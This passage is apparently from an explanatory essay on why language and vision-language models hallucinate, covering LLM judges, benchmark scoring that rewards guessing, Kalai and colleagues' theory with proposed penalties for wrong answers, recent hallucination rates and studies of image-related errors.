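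Even with retrieval, the judge can rely on its own knowledge. In LongWiki, the retrieval step found no good evidence for the claim that human hair is made of keratin, and Bang and colleagues suspect that the judge accepted it from memory. The claim was correct, but the judge could also accept a false one if it had learned the same common error as the tested model. The risk is greater because Llama models write the questions, supply the reference answers and judge the results in a benchmark that also ranks Llama models. Human checks of PreciseWikiQA found that 97.2% of the reference answers were correct and that the judge marked about 95.6% of answers correctly, but LongWiki's verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 76.8% of 500 claims.

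Recent work has found similar problems with other judges. Saeed and Razniewski asked a human annotator to review 99 verdicts by GPT-4.1-nano, 33 of each kind. The annotator classed only 24 claims as contradicted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong. Its other verdicts were more accurate, and errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so the annotator's overall share of supported claims was close to the judge's. The judge is accurate enough to rank models but not to determine whether a particular sentence is false.

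In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model repeatedly rewrite a prompt to provoke hallucinations in another. A small Llama model judged each answer, scoring the severity of hallucination from 0 to 100, and its feedback guided the rewriting. A human expert who rescored 50 answers differed from the judge by a median of 4 points. But when an even smaller Llama model replaced the judge, the average score for unsupported additions fell from 82 to 62. Some of that drop could reflect less severe hallucinations, since the new judge's feedback also shaped the prompts. Both judges had a source text to compare with the answer, which should be easier than judging an answer from memory.

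Average scores can also hide differences between models, because two models with the same hallucination rate may fabricate in response to quite different questions. Lee and colleagues gave 200 of the finished prompts to five models, and each model received a severity score of at least 80 on between 107 and 114 of them. Yet the scores on individual prompts were almost uncorrelated between models.

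### The subjects that no test reaches

Even a better judge can't settle a claim when nobody has written down the evidence. In the LongWiki check, human annotators couldn't settle 5% of the claims using Wikipedia, and in another 15.4% of cases the evidence existed but the program failed to retrieve it. "Not found" can therefore mean that the model invented the claim, that the reference lacks the information, or that the search missed it.

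The choice of reference seems to matter more for some questions than for others. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and reported very little effect on a set of prompts about specific objects. Amatya and colleagues used biographies and general factual questions, and found that changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did. Changing the judge or the value of K also had a larger effect than the training.

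The gaps in evidence are largest for obscure subjects. In Saeed and Razniewski's study, models chose which subjects to write about, and only 56.7% of those subjects had Wikipedia pages. For the rest, the researchers searched 133 vetted websites. Where they found usable evidence about a subject, the websites supported 57.6% of the claims. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same collection of articles, reports that 28.2% of the subjects outside Wikipedia returned no usable evidence. The 57.6% therefore covers only the better-documented subjects outside Wikipedia, and the true figure for the whole group is unknown.

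Other benchmarks exclude such subjects from the start. For FActScore, Min and colleagues sampled only people with Wikipedia pages, and LongWiki uses only the more prominent half of its pages. Evaluators need something to check claims against, but models also seem to fabricate most about people who rarely appear in their training text, so the tests have the least coverage where the problem is probably worst. The schoolteacher isn't famous enough for FActScore and, being real, can't appear in NonExistentRefusal. An evaluator could invent a similar teacher and count how often a model supplies a career. This would measure how readily the model fabricates biographies of unknown people, but it wouldn't establish whether the real teacher ever went to Kenya.

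## Why do models guess when they do not know?

A chatbot with no information about the retired schoolteacher could say "I don't know". Chatbots sometimes do, but they often invent a detail instead. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI. The journal Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

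"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining gives a model a tendency to make up details, even if all of the training text is true. Post-training could remove this tendency, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

In November 2025, three chatbots gave wrong answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

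### From writing an answer to judging one

The first part of the argument compares writing a valid text with the simpler task of recognizing one. Suppose every plausible text belongs either to a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", or to a set E of errors. Kalai and colleagues define an "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which a program must label examples as valid or not. Half of the examples are valid texts, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

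Any language model can do this labelling, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of examples it mislabels, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. So a model that can't distinguish valid texts from errors will also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels examples.

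The proof treats the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. The model labels an error as valid when it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the labelling task, less than half that probability, which explains the factor of two. The model labels a valid text as an error when it gives that text very little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other texts below the 1/|E| threshold, and nearly all of those are errors when |E| is much larger than |V|.

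The simplest case is a birthday that never appears in the training text. No method of labelling dates for that person as valid or invalid beats a coin toss, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 50%. There are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid answers, so |V|/|E| is at most about 0.5%. A calibrated model that always names a date will therefore be wrong more than 99% of the time, as with random guessing.

The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns that they learn well.

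### What calibration means here

The bound is of little use for a model with a large δ, so the argument depends on pretrained models being calibrated. δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in the source of the training text. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a weather forecaster's average prediction matches how often it rains. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

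We can expect δ to be small after pretraining. If the model produced these texts too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This is consistent with a published test on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

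The same theorem implies that a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues don't regard hallucination as inevitable, though. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would imitate human text poorly, and pretraining rewards close imitation.

### Facts that appear only once

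For facts that follow no pattern, the theory gives a more specific estimate. A question is a "singleton" if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

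The other terms are small only when there are many examples. With a billion birthday examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples, it falls below 8%, because the √N term alone subtracts almost 12 points.

Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though the model could have memorized them, because they help estimate how much the text leaves out. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, there are probably many species the birdwatcher hasn't seen, and the chance that the next bird belongs to one of them is about a fifth. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts.

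The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The training text carries no information about a birthday it never mentions, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. However the model labeled the possible dates, half of its labels will be wrong on average.

For this result, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, and that there is only one way to write each fact. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail. For instance, users who ask about private people more often than the training text mentions them should see more wrong answers.

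Another assumption has the opposite effect. The theorem treats each answer as random and unrelated to anything else the model knows. That is nearly true of birthdays, but a teacher's name and home town are decent clues to the country where he or she worked, so a model can guess such facts better than the theorem implies.

The singleton rate also doesn't explain some errors, such as invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Academic papers appear on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, but the singleton rate is at best a minimum for the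 hallucination rate.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach a pretrained model to abstain when it doesn't know, and to some extent they do. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

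Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 63.2%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

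It is harder to show that such leaderboards cause the guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that the scoring favors guessing and that developers publish these scores, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing results from this. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so leaderboards are not the only thing developers care about.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

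p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%.) A model that is 50% sure can expect

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1

so it should decline. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer. With no penalty, the model that is 50% sure expects half a point from guessing.

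Some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have also penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that evaluators state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", and that they do this on the main benchmarks instead of building more tests devoted to hallucination. When the penalty is stated, a model doesn't have to infer how cautious to be, and the same model can guess freely on one test and hold back on another.

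### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four models in February 2026 to see what difference the scoring makes. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave using a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; otherwise it answers "I don't know".

The table shows the results. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a penalty.

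| Model | Correct, ordinary → with check | Wrong, ordinary → with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, ordinary → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, every model scored higher with the check.

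The check also helped at stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The models nearly always declined more questions as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too many.

Some of the benefit comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the model knows about it. When graders applied a 1-point penalty that the question didn't mention, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with the check. Stating the rule matters more when there is no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess. The same instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%. Its caution had put it behind the more reckless o4-mini, which scored 20.2%, but with the instruction it scored slightly higher.

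The Nature article also reports that the check improved scores by one or two points when the stated penalty was zero. The method was slightly different in that case. Declining is pointless without a penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, and the gain is not evidence about abstention.

Nobody trained a model under the new scoring. The experiment shows which methods the new scores would favor, but not that developers would adopt the scores or that users would see fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be.

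### Does better calibration help if the knowledge is missing?

A model can't learn a fact by becoming better calibrated. If the chatbot correctly declines to describe the teacher's career, the user still knows nothing about it. GPT-5-mini was cautious on SimpleQA, but even when it guessed freely, it answered fewer than one question in four correctly.

Kalai and colleagues accept this. They argue that no model will ever be able to answer every question, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and that declining to answer is much better than inventing an answer. They add that a model can need less ability to recognize that it can't answer a question than to answer it correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

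The objection partly confuses two meanings of "calibration". In the theorem, a calibrated model produces likely texts about as often as they occur in its source. If it has no idea of somebody's birthday, it may give each date a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated, and then write one of them as though it were a fact. This kind of calibration explains why pretrained models make things up. Under the penalty scheme, a model should instead answer only when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and it describes how a finished model could avoid making things up.

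A more serious limit is that wrong answers can be penalized only if somebody knows the right ones. SimpleQA has an answer key, but there is none for questions about the teacher's years in Kenya. Training with penalties might teach a model a general habit of declining when unsure, which would extend to questions about the teacher. It might also teach the model to be careful only with the kinds of questions that appear in tests. The SimpleQA experiment can't show which of these would happen.

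The scheme also fits short questions better than long answers. The chatbot added the detail about Kenya to a biography without being asked about it, and should have left that sentence out or marked it as a guess. Kalai and colleagues can fit a biography into their theory by counting it as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they concede that degrees of error would make more sense. They also describe their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" as incomplete.

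### Could a model avoid errors by giving up calibration?

The singleton result extends a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. They showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate at about the rate of the "missing mass", the probability that the next statement from the source of the training text is new to the model. The theorem covers only calibrated models, so an uncalibrated model might hallucinate less.

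Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough within that theory. They define a model's innovation rate, I, as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, U the set of statements absent from the training text, and α a small probability that the bound fails. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the hallucination rate is at least

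I × (1 − K/(α|U|))

If there are 100,000 unseen statements for every true one, and α is 1%, at least 99.9% of the model's new statements are false. This lower bound does not depend on calibration. A model can avoid hallucinating entirely only if it never produces anything new.

Das and Srivastava also fix a weakness in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 result. One version of the older bound contains an error term that grows with the size of the training text, so with enough text the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. This left open the possibility that more data alone could end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had ruled this out by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements, and Das and Srivastava rule it out without that assumption. However, their missing-mass bound divides the missing mass by K + 1, so the guaranteed hallucination rate is tiny when there are millions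 of true statements.

The 99.9% figure follows almost directly from the theory's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real models can do better because they can multiply numbers or combine two facts from different pages. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple word-prediction programs trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation and hallucination rose together, but they counted text as hallucination when a judge didn't think it could be a review. They say the relationship may not hold for modern models.

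Their result is also compatible with the main claim of Kalai and colleagues. "I don't know" presumably appears many times in any large training text, so a model that gives this answer isn't producing a new phrase.

### Current rates of wrong answers

For recent models, the most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines the hallucination rate as

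wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers about 9. So even the most accurate model gives a wrong answer to about 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

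Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for several other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 50%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and the related Argon model had a rate of 4%. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the published figures, and how each model would score if errors were penalized more heavily.

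| Model (reasoning setting) | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

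Fable is well ahead if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. At a penalty of 3 points, it roughly ties with both Gemini models, and at 9 it would score higher by declining every question. Nobody told the models about the penalties of 3 or 9, and they might have answered more cautiously if someone had. Still, which of these models is most reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

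The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets more questions right. If Fable correctly answered one of the questions it now declines, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), even though it made no more mistakes. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, which fits the argument about Māori.

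Voss's claim in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (November 2026) that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time is misleading. The figure seems to describe only Carbon's medium reasoning setting, for which Artificial Analysis gives a rate of about 4%, compared with 11% at the high setting. It is also a share of the questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss mentions that Carbon got at least 45% right, so its wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of the total.

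Models have improved a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis launched the first version of the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 88%, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions and hardly ever declined to answer. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Fable's score of 67 is on a harder set.

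Artificial Analysis has also moved a little way toward the scoring that Kalai and colleagues want. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests. According to Raschka, who writes about language models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total in version 5.0, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 still leads the index, with 65 points.

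## Do the same causes produce errors about images?

The theory of guessing fits the Kenya story well, because a chatbot with no information about the schoolteacher's career can only guess or decline. It fits the invented bench less well, because the user supplied a photograph of the park. The model may still have guessed, if it couldn't make out part of the picture clearly and filled it in, which would be much like fabrication from memory. Or the picture may have been clear enough, and the model wrote "bench" anyway because parks usually have benches, which would be more like writing a summary that contradicts its article.

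### Where a description can go wrong

Bai and colleagues review the causes that researchers have proposed, several of which concern the path from the image to the language model. The vision encoder may misidentify an object or lose a fine detail, and the language model then never receives the correct information.

The connector between the encoder and the language model can also be weak. A simple projector keeps most of the information, but its output remains unlike the language model's representations of words. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between image tokens and word tokens in three LLaVA models. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average was only about 0.06 to 0.08. The language model therefore receives the image information in a different form from words, though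 the low similarity doesn't show that any information is missing. Another kind of connector, the Q-Former, produces output closer to the word representations but loses fine visual detail.

Training data can cause errors too. Most training examples ask about things that are in the picture, so the correct answer is rarely "no". This may be why several models answered "yes" to nearly every question in POPE.

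Training descriptions may also contain more detail than the model can detect in the image. For LLaVA, GPT-4 wrote descriptions without seeing the pictures, based on objects that vision programs had recognized. A model that learns to match such descriptions may mention details whether or not it can detect them. Bai and colleagues treat this as an open question, since other researchers blame descriptions that leave too much out. If excess detail does cause errors, the explanation is very close to the theory of guessing, because the model learns what a full answer looks like and produces one even when it lacks the evidence.

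Other causes lie in the language model, which is usually much larger than the vision encoder. A model may call a red banana yellow because bananas are nearly always yellow in its training text. It may report a microwave in a kitchen that has only a refrigerator, because the two often appear together. As an answer gets longer, the model gives more weight to the words it has already written and less to the image, which could help explain why longer descriptions tend to contain more invented objects.

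Missing knowledge can also lead to errors about visible things. Chen and colleagues give the example of a laser beam bending inside a piece of glass. The model failed to recognize refraction and described an extra beam that wasn't there.

A text-only model has no encoder or projector to lose information, but it shares the causes of error that lie in the language model. The comparison with fabrication therefore depends on how many errors about images start in the language model rather than before it.

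### Language hallucination and visual illusion

In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to count two kinds of error separately. They call an answer a "language hallucination" if the model draws it from its parameters regardless of the image, and a "visual illusion" if the model misreads the image. Their benchmark has 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. They edited 181 of the images by hand, often changing the correct answer, and then compared a model's answers to the same question under different conditions.

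Without a map, GPT-4V correctly answered that Delaware is farther north than Arizona. It gave the same answer when shown a map edited to swap the two states, an error that Guan and colleagues call language hallucination. They call it a visual illusion when a model answers correctly without an image but incorrectly with an unedited one.

Visual illusion accounted for 46% of GPT-4V's failures and language hallucination for 22%, while the other 32% were mixed or uncertain. For LLaVA-1.5, the shares were 51%, 26% and 23%. This is a little surprising, because Guan and colleagues mostly emphasize language bias in their discussion. They do have some evidence for it, since GPT-4V's accuracy was 80% on the easy questions but 38% on those about edited images.

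However, their rule can't reliably separate the two causes. A model that fails to detect the swapped states gives the same answer as one that detects them but doesn't use them. Visual illusion is also partly a default category, because it includes most wrong or uncertain answers about an image that don't fit the pattern for language hallucination.

### Newer tests of the split

*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds another possible source of error, a misleading statement in the question. For example, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers while the question wrongly mentions six, and drones usually have four. An answer of eight, six or four then indicates whether the model followed the picture, the misleading statement or its prior knowledge. Across 11 open models, 18% to 52% of answers followed prior knowledge and 2% to 40% followed the misleading statement. The best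 model, gemma-4-31B, followed the picture 80% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the language prior. The answer that fits prior knowledge is always option A, so a model that prefers option A looks like one with a strong prior. Lu and colleagues check that each model can answer when the picture, the text and common knowledge all agree, but a model could pass that check without using the picture, and they never establish that it can count eight propellers.

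In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) first ask each model a question without the image, then measure how often it keeps a wrong answer once it has the image. This avoids assuming that all models have the same expectations. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to an arithmetic problem. When asked what he wrote, most of the leading models answered 114, the result they expected. Across 4,500 items, GPT-5.5 kept its wrong answer 26% of the time, the lowest rate among the 24 models. The highest was 72%, for a very small version of LLaVA-OneVision.

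Larger models did better overall in Ma and colleagues' results, although the paper concludes that they do not. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell from 52% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 30% for the one with 38 billion. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it fell from 63% at 3 billion to 37% at 72 billion. The paper's conclusion may still hold for some categories of question. The measure also has the same weakness as the others, since a model that could see nothing in the image would probably keep its original answer every time.

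Their attempt to reduce these errors is better evidence that the language model causes some of them. After they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences describing real exceptions to its strongest expectations, the error rate fell from 43% to 35%, so training on text changed how the model answered questions about pictures. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the training sentences and the benchmark's scenarios, so some overlap in subject matter may have helped.

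*DO-Bench* (2026) varies the two causes separately, using questions about whether an object is present. Some of its tests use the same picture but strengthen the hints in the text. Others improve the view in steps, from the whole scene to a close crop of the object. If a model fails with the whole scene but succeeds with the crop, poor perception is the more likely cause. The models differed both in how easily the text misled them and in how well they perceived objects, so a single cause is unlikely to explain all errors about objects.

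Models don't always follow the language prior, either. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models answered 86% to 96% of questions correctly when asked what a picture showed, even if the picture contradicted common knowledge. When the question asked for common knowledge instead, which is like asking what color bananas usually are while showing a red one, accuracy fell to between 18% and 56% because the models often reported what they saw. Whether models follow the picture or the prior seems to depend heavily on the pictures and the wording of the question.

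### The same fact by name and by picture

Asking for the same fact in two ways gives a cleaner comparison. A researcher can ask who Robin Williams's spouse is, and then show a photograph of Williams and ask for the spouse of the person in it. If the model recognizes Williams and can answer when given his name, neither poor recognition nor missing knowledge explains a wrong answer about the photograph.

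In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 15,395 pictures, mostly of celebrities but also of landmarks, paintings and logos. They asked five models to name the subject of each picture and, for each model, kept only the subjects it named correctly.

Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 vision-language models on questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They drew from a pool of 15,000 questions, dropped those whose subject the model misidentified, and continued until each model had answered 1,000. Eleven of the models did worse with a picture than the text-only comparison did with a name.

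*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on foods, landmarks, everyday objects and handwritten digits. The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the subject of the picture and answered correctly when given both the picture and the subject's name. They also removed questions that the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random pixels.

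The table shows some of the results.

| Experiment | Model | Number tested | Correct by name | Correct by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 subjects | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 subjects | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 3,143 subjects | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,000 questions | 30% | 19% |
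| Venhoff and colleagues | Pixtral-Large-124B | 1,000 questions | 68% | 56% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 questions | 77% | 73% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 1,000 questions | 46% | 46% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1,000 questions | 49% | 53% |
| Ashok and colleagues | Average of seven models | About 792 pairs per model and dataset | 84.7% | 42.1% |

Venhoff and colleagues report relative falls in accuracy, which look larger than the differences in the table. For example, they report a 43.9% fall for LLaVA-MORE-8B, whose accuracy went from 41% to 23%, a difference of 18 percentage points. Some of the smallest differences could be due to chance.

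Ashok and colleagues found a much larger gap, partly because of how they chose their questions. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when given the subject's name, which raises the score for named subjects. They also removed questions that a model could guess without knowing the subject, which probably lowers the score for pictured subjects. Their result is good evidence that a gap exists, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary users would encounter one.

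For nine of the 14 models, Venhoff and colleagues tested the questions that named their subject on the original text-only model, before its developers trained it on images. That training may have changed what the language model can recall, so the two tests may differ in more than whether the subject was named or shown. Cohen and colleagues and Ashok and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the same model with both names and images.

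The gap is harder to interpret without a check on recognition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 questions about pictures for *VisualSimpleQA* and reworded each so that a model could answer it from text alone. They keep questions even if the model misidentifies the picture, so their gap combines recognition errors with failures to recall a fact about something the model recognized.

A picture can also help. Cohen and colleagues note that a French national team uniform can reveal that an athlete speaks French, even if the model couldn't tell this from the athlete's name.

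### Is the subject recognized too late?

A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Earlier research on text-only models found that early layers retrieve facts about a subject at the tokens that spell its name. Venhoff and colleagues argue that some vision-language models recognize a pictured subject only after those layers. They trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from a model's internal state at each layer. The classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in three LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have little or no gap.

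To test whether this causes the errors, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions per LLaVA model that the model had answered incorrectly but its text-only original had answered correctly. They copied the output of certain early layers from the text-only model into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same output into random positions. The 35% may be slightly high because they report the best of several ranges of layers. The missing early retrieval seems to cause some of the errors, but most remained after this intervention.

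Cohen and colleagues found similar signs of delay by replacing a model's representation of one picture with that of another partway through processing. LLaVA-1.5-7B could process a photograph of LeBron James for 13 layers, receive the representation of the Spotify logo at layer 14, and still answer "Spotify". Such swaps usually stopped making a difference only after about layer 20, which leaves few layers for finding a related fact. When the researchers asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a photograph, a common mistake was to name the person pictured.

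One of their results fits this explanation less well. Two LLaVA-MORE models could identify some subjects using image representations from the first few layers. If late recognition were the whole problem, the gap should have been smaller for these subjects, but it was about 18 percentage points in both models, compared with 15 and 17 points for subjects that needed more layers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the subject's identity may be present early but not reach the question's tokens in time.

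Ashok and colleagues call the problem a "linking failure" but don't identify which part of a model's design or training causes it. In LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, correct answers began to gain probability in earlier layers than incorrect ones. This is consistent with a delay, but it is only a correlation.

If late recognition is the problem, having the model write down what it sees before answering should help, because it can then retrieve facts from its own text. When Venhoff and colleagues tried this, Pixtral-Large's score rose from 56% to 71%, almost matching the 72% its text-only version reached when it also reasoned first. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash closed their gaps entirely, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%.

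Reasoning had the opposite effect in the test by Ma and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B kept its wrong expectation 48% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 43% without it. Writing more seems to help a model recall facts about something it has recognized, but it may hurt when the answer depends on a surprising detail in the picture. This is a good reason to treat failing to recall a fact and misreporting a visible detail as different failures.

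Late recognition is probably less of a problem in current models. Venhoff and colleagues found gaps of at most four points in the five models trained on images and text together from the start.

These errors also differ from the Kenya story because the model has often learned the fact but fails to retrieve it. It is then in much the same position as a model that never learned the fact, and it can guess or decline to answer. The experiments are poor evidence of which it would do. Venhoff and colleagues, for instance, required an answer of one to five words and didn't mention that the model could decline.

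### A correct name and an invented history

One answer can contain both claims that the user can check against an image and claims that they can't. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a town hall, and the model names the building correctly but invents a fire that destroyed its tower in 1911. If the name is above the door, the user can check it immediately. They probably can't confirm or refute the fire from the photograph.

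If a model names the subject of an image correctly, that is weak evidence that the rest of its answer is correct. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the right answer to only 28% of Cohen and colleagues' questions about subjects it had named correctly. GPT-4o did much better on Venhoff and colleagues' questions, but still got 27% wrong after identifying the picture.

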